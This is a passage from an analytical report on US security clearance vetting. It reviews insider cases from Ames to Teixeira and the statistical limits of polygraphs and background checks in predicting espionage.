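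The case for monitoring also weakens as it extends to people with less access to secrets. Overbaugh argued for including staff outside national security positions because they could still do damage through misconduct. A benefits officer could steal taxpayers' data, for example, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any job, and it sets no obvious limit once low-risk staff join the system in 2027.

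Agencies have held back most on social media. A 2016 directive lets them collect public posts but forbids them to ask for passwords or require people to log in to private accounts. According to ClearanceJobsBlog's *security clearance reform*, most agencies have avoided even this collection, partly because they lack the staff and expertise to review the posts. One fear is that officials would punish people for their opinions. The blog describes a contractor who obtained a clearance after a hearing despite having shown interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and a militia movement. One case can't show how adjudicators would treat thousands of flagged posts, and few people would want to defend their posts at a hearing.

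Monitoring can also expose whistleblowers. In 2014 Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden asked how it would affect employees who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, answered that monitoring staff who came across a protected disclosure were not meant to report it to agency leaders. An employee who contacts an inspector general from a work computer has to trust the staff who read the captured messages to follow that policy.

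## How cleared insiders got past the system

The government had vetted and cleared the people behind its worst security breaches of the past forty years. In most of these cases, a colleague or supervisor saw a warning sign and either did not report it or reported it to someone who did not act. Congressional committees, inspectors general and courts later reconstructed what went wrong.

### Suspicion that colleagues explained away

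Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962. In September 1983 he became head of the branch that looked for security problems in the agency's Soviet operations, which gave him access to every CIA case involving a Soviet intelligence officer. In April 1985, in debt after separating from his first wife, he offered to sell information to the KGB for $50,000. That June he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Soviet authorities executed several of the people he betrayed. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

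The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a long record of drinking and carelessness. In 1976 Ames left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. After a traffic accident in Mexico City, he was too drunk to answer the police. A supervisor in Rome recalled him being drunk about three times a week. His managers usually gave him a verbal warning or did nothing, and little of this reached his personnel file. One supervisor in Mexico asked for an assessment of his drinking, but Ames attended only one counseling session, and his next managers never learned of the request.

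His spending was even more conspicuous. In 1989, on a salary of less than $70,000, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, about four times his take-home pay. He told colleagues that his second wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, and most of them believed it. The security officer in Rome raised his spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but the story about Rosario's family seems to have settled the matter. The CIA had investigated Rosario before the marriage but did not check her family's finances in Colombia.

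In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. Everyone else had accepted that the money came from his wife Rosario's family, but the colleague knew the couple well and knew her family was not wealthy. The center had one investigator for such cases. He found no record of a mortgage on the house, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department told him about three large cash transactions, the earliest from 1985. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he returned, his superiors assigned him to leads they considered more pressing. He had recently investigated another officer who was spending far more than his salary, and that money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

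Ames also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1986 the examiner noticed a reaction when Ames was asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but accepted Ames's explanation. FBI examiners who studied the charts in 1993 saw signs of deception on that question and on another about disclosing secrets. By then they knew Ames was a suspect, which may have made the charts seem clearer than they had been in 1986.

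In 1984 the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of the agency's clandestine service agreed, but the committee found no record that anyone carried out the decision. Ames was still in the same job when he handed over the names in June 1985.

A joint CIA and FBI team finally matched Ames's bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. He pleaded guilty in April 1994 and received a life sentence. According to *Congressional Report, Tuesday, November 1* (1994), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found "gross negligence" in the clandestine service and called the CIA director's reprimands of 11 managers "seriously inadequate". Congress then required agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information had reached a foreign power. In *Oversight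 Over Intelligence Activities* (1995), the committee called its legislation the most significant on counterintelligence that Congress had ever passed. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, required people with clearances to let investigators see their financial records.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly against Soviet spies, had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979. He betrayed dozens of sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them. Unlike Ames, he looked like a model employee. He had six children, attended Mass every day, was strongly anti-Communist, and had no problem with alcohol, drugs or gambling.

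Hanssen's warning signs appeared at work. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes repeated security breaches during his career. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning, and to British intelligence after FBI managers had decided against it. He broke into his colleagues' computers, then reported this to his managers as proof that the system was insecure, and they accepted his explanation. Later, technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking software, and he said he had needed it to connect a printer. None of these breaches appeared in his personnel or security file. Colleagues who distrusted him tried to limit what he saw, but only informally.

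In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, another FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and told a supervisor in Chicago. The supervisor did nothing, partly because there was no rule on where to send such a report. Wauck and the supervisor remember the conversation differently, but the inspector general's office concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify an inquiry.

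In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. It reinvestigated him once, in 1996. The investigators could not see his personnel file or credit reports, did not interview him, and spoke mainly to references he had supplied. After Ames's arrest, FBI managers had proposed random polygraph tests, but their superiors refused, largely because they feared that innocent agents would fail.

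Meanwhile, the FBI was looking for a spy in the wrong agency. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although some of the lost operations belonged to the FBI. Poor document control made such an inquiry difficult. In 1986, the FBI tried to list everyone who had known about two sources the Soviets had arrested, but couldn't.

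In late 2000, a former Russian intelligence officer sold material from Moscow's file on the spy to the FBI, reportedly for about $7 million. Agents identified the spy as Hanssen when they recognized his voice on a recording. They arrested him in February 2001. He pleaded guilty that July and received a life sentence.

The FBI then added polygraph tests to its five-year reinvestigations, introduced random tests, created a Security Division and planned a financial disclosure program. Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) reports that a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster found a harder problem, which was that agents saw security work as a threat to their careers. The computer system that Hanssen had searched for signs of an investigation into himself was still insecure in mid-2003. The FBI did not want to repair it because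 a replacement was due that December, but it abandoned the replacement in 2005.

Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he faced a polygraph the next year, and Hanssen said financial disclosure would have deterred him most. Convicted spies have an interest in blaming lax security, but Hanssen's behavior supports him. He stopped spying in December 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA had started a new search for a spy. He attributed the pause to guilt, but the inspector general's office doubted this.

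### A weak investigation and too much access

Edward Snowden obtained his first Top Secret clearance in 2005 to work as a security guard at a University of Maryland research center. He became a CIA computer technician in 2006 and an NSA contractor in 2009. As a system administrator, he could open files unrelated to his duties. In 2012 and 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified documents, and in June 2013 newspapers began publishing stories based on them.

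Edward Snowden's CIA managers had worried about him, but for reasons unrelated to leaking. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a supervisor recorded six counseling sessions with him between October 2007 and April 2008. He quarreled with senior officers and once flew home from his overseas post against orders. In early 2009 the CIA attached a warning to his record in the database that intelligence agencies use to check one another's clearances. The NSA had checked his record about three weeks earlier and found no warning, and the database did not alert the NSA when the CIA added one.

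The House committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known about the warning. When his employer tried to assign him to CIA work in 2010, the CIA refused him access because of the warning, but the NSA continued to trust him.

U.S. Investigations Services, a private company, carried out Edward Snowden's periodic reinvestigation in 2011 for the Office of Personnel Management. The investigators did not verify his CIA employment, interview his former supervisors there or check his account of an earlier security violation. The only character references they obtained were his mother and his girlfriend. Government reviewers later called the investigation incomplete. The Justice Department separately accused the company of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without properly reviewing them. The company's parent settled in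 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments, without admitting liability.

A better investigation might have found the CIA's concerns about Snowden, but they pointed to a difficult employee rather than a leaker. His colleagues in Hawaii thought him clever, arrogant and often late, and one remembered that he had defended Chelsea Manning. None of this would ordinarily end a clearance. When another administrator asked why he was storing so much data, Snowden gave a plausible answer, since his job involved moving large numbers of files for the agency.

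The committee therefore put more weight on computer controls. It judged that relatively simple ones, including a two-person rule for copying files to portable devices, would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA listed such improvements after the leak, but many were unfinished in July 2014 and four were still unfinished in August 2016. The clearance database now sends the alert that was missing in 2009. Federal prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and violations of the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since then and has not stood trial.

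### Warnings in the unit and an open network

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, deployed to Iraq in October 2009 at age 21. Testimony at her court-martial showed that a supervisor had advised against taking her. In December 2009 she overturned a table during a counseling session, and another soldier had to restrain her.

Paul Adkins, the senior sergeant in Chelsea Manning's section, wrote memos about her mental state but did not have her access suspended. In April 2010 she emailed him a photograph of herself dressed as a woman and explained that distress over her gender was affecting her work. He did not pass the email to the officers above him at the time, and he testified that the section needed her analysis. Commanders removed her from intelligence work only in May, after she had punched another soldier. By then she had sent WikiLeaks more than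 700,000 documents, including battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and State Department cables.

The cables were unrelated to her job of assessing threats to her brigade near Baghdad. The State Department had made them available on SIPRNet so that other agencies could use them. The need-to-know rule depended on users choosing not to open files they didn't need for their work. She was exposed when she confided in a former hacker online and he told the authorities, not by any government system.

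In 2013 a court-martial convicted Manning of most of the charges, including violations of the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. The judge sentenced her to 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. The Army demoted Adkins. The State Department took its cable database off SIPRNet, and Obama then issued his 2011 order on classified networks.

### Supervisors who did not report

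Twelve years after that order, the military failed to stop a similar leak. Jack Teixeira, an Airman First Class in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base and held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information. From early 2022 he posted classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to friends on Discord, an online chat platform.

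In September 2022, Jack Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence he did not need. In October they told him to stop looking deeply into intelligence reports, and in January 2023 a supervisor again saw him viewing material unrelated to his work. They recorded these incidents in memos but did not remove his access. The FBI arrested him that April, after documents he had posted spread to larger groups.

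The secretary of the Air Force ordered an inspector general's investigation of the unit, separate from the criminal case, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. The inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's chain of supervision knew of as many as four suspicious incidents between them. Some deliberately held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would have shortened the leaks by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

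The unit had also blurred the limits of need-to-know. Leaders encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, and Teixeira could reasonably have thought that some of his reading was welcome. Night shifts had little supervision. Commanders had not received the results of his background investigation, so they did not know that he had been suspended from high school for remarks about weapons and threats. The adjudicator may have been right to give a teenager's remarks little weight, but commanders might have taken the later incidents more seriously had they known about the suspension.

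MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, faced discipline for dereliction of duty. The Air Force relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other organizations. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defense information, and in November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years. A court-martial in 2025 added a dishonorable discharge but no more prison time.

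The supervisors reasoned much as Aaron Alexis's employer had before the Navy Yard shooting. They knew the person, thought they could handle the problem themselves, and expected a formal report to do more damage than the problem. As they saw it, if they filed a report, the unit could lose a trained technician and a young man's career might end over some notes. They could not see his activity on Discord, which would have shown them how serious the notes were.

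### Two cases from 2025

Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and did IT work for its Insider Threat Division, with a Top Secret clearance. In May 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with trying to give national defense information to a foreign government. According to the charging documents, he wrote to a friendly country offering it intelligence and saying he did not share the Trump administration's values. Someone told the FBI about the message in March, and an agent posing as a representative of that country answered it. Prosecutors allege that Laatsch left classified information for the agent in a park in northern Virginia and asked for citizenship in exchange.

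Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to two counts of retaining and transmitting national defense information. He had leaked Top Secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran, and they appeared on social media in October 2024. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

Prosecutors supplied most of the public information about both men, so any warnings that colleagues missed may not have been made public. The cases show that agencies can now trace a leak much faster. The FBI arrested Rahman less than a month after the documents appeared, and prosecutors could say on which day he had opened and printed them. In the Hanssen case, the FBI couldn't say who had seen a file. Better records helped to find Rahman but did not stop him from taking the documents, and in Laatsch's case the FBI depended on a tip.

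### Conscience and the public interest

Ames spied for money. The KGB had paid or promised him about $2.7 million by 1989, and he told a senator he had realized there was as much money as he could ever use. Hanssen also wanted money, but the inspector general's office gave at least as much weight to low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with spying and a belief that he would get away with it. Teixeira's lawyers said he had wanted to inform his friends about world events, and he never claimed to be exposing wrongdoing.

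Manning and Snowden both said they had acted in the public interest. Manning told the court that she had wanted to start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy. The files she leaked included a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Iraq Body Count estimated that the Iraq reports recorded about 15,000 previously unreported civilian deaths. However, the Afghan reports also named people who had helped American forces. At her sentencing hearing, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage said he knew of no one killed because a name had appeared in the documents. His testimony answers the most serious accusation, that the leak got people killed, but not the charge that she put the people named at risk without their knowledge.

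Snowden said he acted because the NSA was secretly collecting information on ordinary people. One program stored records of the numbers that American telephone customers dialed. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. NBC News' *House Committee* notes that his disclosures led Congress to end the NSA's storage of those records. His supporters argue that the public could not have learned of the program any other way. Judges had approved it in secret and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it, so a complaint through official channels would have gone to people who had let it continue.

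The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence rejects this defense. Its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) calls Snowden a disgruntled employee and says the committee voted unanimously to adopt its findings. Snowden said his breaking point was the director of national intelligence's misleading testimony to Congress in March 2013, but the committee found that he had begun copying files in July 2012, eight months earlier and a few weeks after managers reprimanded him. It also found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any official, although he says he told more than ten.

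The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics strongly disputed the committee's conclusions. The committee's evidence on his motive is weaker than its evidence on his clearance, because it did not interview him and relied on officials who had read summaries of interviews with his co-workers. Their accounts also conflict. One co-worker from before his time in Hawaii remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, while another said Snowden did not dispute the legality of the NSA's work. He could have both resented his managers and objected to surveillance, and the timing of the reprimand doesn't rule out either.

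The committee's strongest argument is about how many documents Snowden took. It found that the vast majority of the 1.5 million documents had nothing to do with privacy and that many concerned military capabilities. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of them. Someone who wanted only to expose the telephone program would have needed very few. The harm done by the rest depends on whether foreign governments obtained them. Snowden says he did not give them to any government. The committee cited a Russian legislator who said that Snowden had, but the evidence it released does not settle the question.

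American espionage law does not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public, so a trial would probably not settle whether it did. Vetting does not settle this either, because adjudicators look for debts, foreign pressure and dishonesty, and an applicant who would later break the law to expose a program they thought illegal might show none of these.

### Which barrier would have stopped each case

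| Person | Barrier that would have done most | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | Moving him to a less sensitive job, as the CIA decided in 1984 | He would have lost direct access to most of the sources he betrayed in June 1985 |
| Hanssen | Financial disclosure and checks on his computer searches | Disclosure might have deterred him; checks would probably have exposed him in 1999 or 2000 |
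| Snowden | Tighter control of administrators' access and copying | He would have taken far fewer documents, or none |
| Manning | Suspending her access after the outburst in December 2009 | She would have lost access before she sent anything to WikiLeaks |
| Teixeira | A full report by his supervisors in September 2022 | The leaks would have ended several months earlier |
| Laatsch | Not known | According to prosecutors, a tip brought in the FBI before any foreign government received the information |
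| Rahman | Not known | Access records helped to identify him only after the leak |

The comparison is most certain for Manning, because the warning came before the leak and a commander already had the power to act on it. Hanssen is the hardest case, because neither need-to-know nor a search of his record would have stopped him from giving the KGB the names of the FBI's best sources in 1985. He had learned much of what he sold through jobs that gave him good reason to see it. A fuller inquiry in 1990 could have ended his second period of spying about a year early, but the Soviets had already executed the sources by then.

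Modern record checks would have helped less in the Ames case than his spending suggests. The Treasury had a record of a large cash deposit he made in 1985. Continuous vetting draws on such financial reports and might have alerted the CIA years before 1990. But Ames handed over the names less than a month after the KGB first paid him, so the alert would probably have come after that.

A poor background investigation was a main failure only in Snowden's case, and he might have kept his clearance even after a good one. In the other cases, the useful barriers were limits on access and reports from coworkers. These are the barriers a busy office has most reason to relax, because enforcing them takes away someone it needs.

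All these judgments were made with hindsight, by reviewers who already knew who the spy or leaker was. The people who had to decide at the time saw similar faults in many colleagues. In 1988 a CIA investigator searching for a Soviet spy examined 90 employees of one office and identified ten suspects, but could not connect any of them to the lost sources. He reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that "no one stands out".

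## How well vetting predicts betrayal

The CIA investigator who could not choose among ten suspects in 1988 at least knew that someone had betrayed the agency's sources. An adjudicator reading an applicant's file doesn't know whether there will ever be a betrayal. Most people with debts, a foreign spouse and a drinking problem still keep every secret for thirty years.

### What the record leaves out

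Wilder (2017) concludes in *Why Spy Now?*, published in the CIA's journal, that there are too few cases of spying for a meaningful statistical analysis of who will become a spy. Wilder counts 20 arrests in 1984 and 1985 combined, two exceptionally busy years when millions of people held clearances.

Studies of betrayal also miss spies who have not been caught. Marta Rita Velazquez, a lawyer at several federal agencies, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, but the charges against her did not become public until 2013 (Herbig 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). Any study during those thirty years would have counted her as a loyal employee.

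No one finds out what people who fail vetting would have done with access. Many doubtful cases never get as far as a refusal. *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000) reports that in 1998 the department denied or revoked about 3,100 clearances and SCI accesses. It closed another 14,703 cases that contained disqualifying information because the person was no longer under its authority.

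Because of these gaps, a low rate of known spying, like a low decertification rate, doesn't show how well the screening works. Here are three invented situations, each starting with a million applicants.

| | Would spy if cleared | Stopped by vetting | Spy with access | Share caught | Known spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vetting | 200 | 180 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Useless vetting, honest applicants | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
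| Useless vetting, poor detection | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The government sees only the last column of the table. To tell the situations apart, it would have to clear a random sample of the people it wanted to refuse and watch what they did, which no agency is likely to try. It could follow people who win their clearances on appeal, as 127 contractors did in 2021. But the judges cleared them because the evidence favored them, and a group that small would probably contain no spy even if its members were a hundred times as likely to spy as other cleared people.

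### Bayes' rule and the polygraph

The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is in the group being screened. Bayes' rule shows how it limits any test. Let b be the base rate of spies, S the share of spies the test flags, and F the share of loyal people it flags by mistake. Then:

P(spy, given a flag) = S·b / (S·b + F·(1−b))

When betrayers are very rare, nearly everyone a test flags is loyal, unless the test wrongly flags only a very small share of loyal people.

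The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies this reasoning to the polygraph. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee of scientists that wrote the report thought polygraph screening could not be that accurate. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most spies, or a high one, to avoid failing loyal employees.

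| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

In the first column b is 0.001, S is 0.8 and F is 0.16, which gives a probability of about 0.005. Raising the threshold removes almost all the false alarms, but six of the eight spies caught at the lower threshold now pass. The stricter test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, compared with 99.9 percent if everyone were passed.

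The polygraph's accuracy has mostly been tested on a different task from security screening. All 57 studies that a National Research Council committee used to measure accuracy asked about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data was 0.86. Security screening doesn't ask about a particular incident, and an honest employee may not know whether an old indiscretion counts as revealing secrets. Screening applicants also requires predicting future spying from past conduct such as drug use. The committee found only one field study directly relevant to screening applicants, and it was flawed. The committee judged the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

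Some of the errors may also fall more heavily on stigmatized groups. The committee cited evidence that truthful members of these groups can show the bodily responses that examiners expect from liars. Spies can also prepare for the test. In 1985 Cuban intelligence gave Velazquez and her friend Ana Montes practice polygraphs during their training in Cuba. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years.

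The polygraph has also helped to catch a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, sold Russia the names of recruits he had trained. He did not pass a routine test in October 1995, which prompted surveillance and a check of his travel and finances. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. The National Research Council recommended that any agency that insisted on polygraph screening treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, as happened here. The case doesn't show how many loyal officers failed in the same period.

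Follow-up checks help because each independent check adds evidence. In the committee's example, failing the test at the low threshold multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five, from 1:999 to about 1:200. Failing a second independent check of the same quality would raise them to 1:40, and failing a third to 1:8. Doctors combine evidence this way when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. But warning signs in personnel files are seldom independent, since a divorce can bring debt, drinking and trouble at work. The committee thought combining methods was promising in theory but found no serious research on it.

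Congress told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph program in light of the committee's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the program to ending polygraph screening.

### Who the known spies were

In 1986 the Defense Department set up a research center on personnel security, after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The center has kept a database of American spies ever since. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people, and Herbig's 2017 study covered 209.

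The database includes people convicted of espionage or closely related crimes. It also includes people who defected, died or accepted a lesser charge, if the evidence of spying was clear. It covers leakers such as Manning and Snowden, as well as some people who exported restricted technology. Researchers coded the cases mainly from news reports, books and other open sources.

Of the 209 people, 138 (about two-thirds) held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the rest is unknown. The share without a clearance rose from 18 percent of those who began before 1980 to 43 percent of those who began after 1989. Most of the 62 worked through an accomplice who had access, passed on unclassified information, or recalled secrets from an earlier job. Vetting can do little about people who pass on unclassified information, or about those who work through an accomplice unless it identifies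 the accomplice.

Herbig identified each person's main motive, which is partly a matter of judgment because spies tend to describe themselves generously after their arrest.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
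| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. Taylor and Snow (2010), who studied Cold War spies, thought that ideology was fading as a motive while money and disgruntlement grew. Among people whose offenses began after 1989, divided loyalties were almost as common a motive as money. Part of the change is real, since travel and the internet make foreign ties easier to keep up, but part comes from counting more kinds of offense, including work as an unregistered foreign agent.

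Blackmail has been a major concern in vetting, yet only five of the 209 spies in the database acted mainly under coercion, and all five began spying before 1980. Foreign services may rarely need to threaten anyone, or vetting may have kept vulnerable people out. The database can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most spies do not seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. Charney (2014) writes in *The Psychology of Espionage* that an organization occasionally hires someone who is hiding such an intention, but more commonly the person's circumstances change later. Herbig's data fit this account: half of those who began spying after 1989 were at least 40 at the time, and nobody was under 20. Interviews at recruitment could not have detected intentions that people formed years later.

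The exceptions include some very damaging spies. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an academic, and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for 30 years because they admired the Cuban revolution. They took no money, so their bank records would have shown no foreign payments.

### Debt, divorce and the missing comparison

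Herbig also counted what had gone wrong in the lives of the 209. The counts are probably too low, because they include only what open sources mentioned.

| Reported about the person | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt before spying | 68 | 33% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
| Greed, or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
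| An extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |

In many cases a problem built up over months until another event, such as one more lawyer's bill, made spying look like a way out. Wilder describes a similar combination of a troubled personality, a crisis and an opportunity to sell secrets. Psychologists find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity in spies, but Wilder adds that most people who will never spy also have some of these traits.

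The table has no column for loyal employees. A third of the spies had trouble with debt, but that fact has little predictive value unless one knows how many other clearance holders did too. If 10 percent of loyal employees did, someone with debt trouble would be about three times as likely to be a spy as the average clearance holder, but the probability would still be tiny because so few clearance holders are spies.

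### A rate per million

Herbig's figures allow a rough estimate of how often cleared people begin to spy. From 1990 to 2015, 37 people who held clearances began to spy, or about 1.4 a year. About 4.2 million people were eligible for classified information in 2019. If the total was about the same from 1990 to 2015, the known rate was roughly 0.3 new spies per million cleared people per year.

The rate depends on the level of clearance. Twenty-six of the 37 held Top Secret clearances, with or without SCI access, which is one a year. Wilder gives 1,220,678 active Top Secret clearances in 2015, so the rate was about 0.8 per million holders a year, compared with about 0.15 for Secret clearances. Top Secret holders were about five times as likely to become known spies, even though investigators had examined them more thoroughly. People with more valuable secrets have more to sell and attract more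 recruiters, so the higher rate isn't evidence against the investigations.

The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because some spies who began after 2000 had probably not been discovered by 2015 and others never will be. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access ever commit treason. At the known rate of 0.3 per million a year, someone who held a clearance for 30 years would have about a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a known spy.

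Continuous vetting, by comparison, generates about 100,000 alerts a year for every million people enrolled, or about 300,000 for each newly discovered spy. Even if there were ten spies for every one discovered, there would be 30,000 alerts per spy. This ratio shows why nobody should expect an alert to identify a spy, but it is not an error rate, because nearly all the alerts concern something else, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan.

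The committee's polygraph example assumed that one employee in a thousand was a spy, which looks too high given this estimate. If the true rate is ten times the known one and a typical spy stays active for three years, about ten in every million cleared people would be spying at a given moment. Testing all million at the low threshold would catch eight of the spies and flag about 160,000 loyal people. Testing them at the high threshold would catch two and flag about 3,900.

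### Whether the criteria predict misconduct

Vetting might predict ordinary misconduct much better than it predicts spying. Misconduct is common enough to study, and the adjudicative guidelines mostly concern it. Criminologists have long found that people with past offenses are more likely to offend again, so a record of arrests and dishonesty probably helps predict later misconduct.

There is little direct research on cleared people. The government's research center commissioned *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services*, a review by Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford of programs for watching cleared personnel, because, it said, basic empirical information on whether such programs worked was lacking. Much later work has examined offenders without comparing them with loyal employees. Herbig summarizes a 2006 study at Carnegie Mellon University that compared spies with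 people who had sabotaged their employers' computers. Both groups tended to have had stressful experiences and to have shown worrying behavior beforehand, and their organizations had often ignored broken rules. Because the study had no loyal comparison group, it could not show whether these features distinguish spies and saboteurs from colleagues who did no harm.

Any such study would also face range restriction. Adjudicators refuse the applicants with the worst records, so the people left to study are more alike than the original applicants were. A criterion that separates good risks from bad ones among applicants can therefore look almost useless among those who passed. Adjudicators also clear some people with past problems because they have found signs of recovery. If those people later behave as well as everyone else, that could mean either that the criterion is worthless or that the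 adjudicators applied it well.

DCSA could test whether an old problem predicts a new one, because it holds the original files and now receives alerts about the same people for years afterwards. It could compare people whose files contained a mitigated debt or drug problem with people whose files were clean, counting later arrests, security violations and revocations in each group. The comparison would not provide reliable evidence about spies.

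### How far adjudicators agree

A decision can't predict much if it depends heavily on who makes it. Carney and Marshall-Mies gave 15 senior adjudicators the same 13 cases, one for each guideline, and asked each independently whether to grant or deny eligibility. The adjudicators agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. In the nine cases that had official decisions, their recommendations matched those decisions only 62 percent of the time.

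Adjudicators choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 62 percent is a poor result. However, the researchers chose complex cases to provoke disagreement. Most files contain nothing serious, and adjudicators would surely agree on those much more often. Nine cases are also too few to support a general figure. The study still suggests that in borderline cases, the outcome depends partly on who reads the file.

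The researchers also asked about 300 adjudicators, judges and appeal board members how adequate each guideline was. They rated the guidelines on money, crime, alcohol and drugs highest. The four they rated lowest were mental health, misuse of computers, foreign preference and outside activities, the last two of which are closer to loyalty. The government has since revised the guidelines, so the rankings may have changed.

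### Deterrence

Vetting may prevent betrayals that investigators would never detect, because people who expect checks may decide not to spy or not to apply. Based on field reports and indirect evidence, the National Research Council thought that polygraph programs probably deterred some people and led some to admit violations. It noted that this benefit comes from people's belief in the test, whether or not the test works. An agency therefore has a reason to let its staff overestimate the polygraph. But managers who overestimate it may relax other precautions, and skilled people may leave or decide not to apply for fear of failing.

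Ames and Hanssen both named checks that might have stopped them. According to Wilder, however, Ames's arrest in February 1994 prompted Nicholson to start spying because he believed he could do better at not getting caught. He began that June, two months after Ames received a life sentence.

Of the known spies who began after 1989, 34 of the 50 whose payment is on record received nothing, and only 3 of 66 avoided prison. These cases cannot show how well punishment deters spying, because the sample leaves out everyone it deterred.

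Deterrence also depends on the chance that colleagues will speak up. Surveillance and tips accounted for about three-fifths of the known detections of spies in Herbig's database. In a 1994 national poll, respondents split evenly on whether people who see someone break security rules should report it at once or first tell the person to stop. In later focus groups, cleared employees said they would report behavior with a clear link to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were more reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or marriage troubles.

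### The defenders' case

Defenders of vetting can accept nearly all of this and still think the system worthwhile. They can say that it keeps out people who lie to investigators, ignore rules or badly need money, that such people can do damage in many ways besides spying, and that the system was never meant to pick out spies.

The rule that doubt counts against the applicant is based on the idea that a wrongful refusal does less harm than a spy. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the applicant and the employer $100,000 in total. Among a million people with ten active spies, a test like the polygraph at the high threshold would stop two spies and wrongly exclude about 3,900 people, at a cost of $390 million. The test is worth using if a spy causes more than about $200 million of harm, which a spy who exposes a network of agents may well do.

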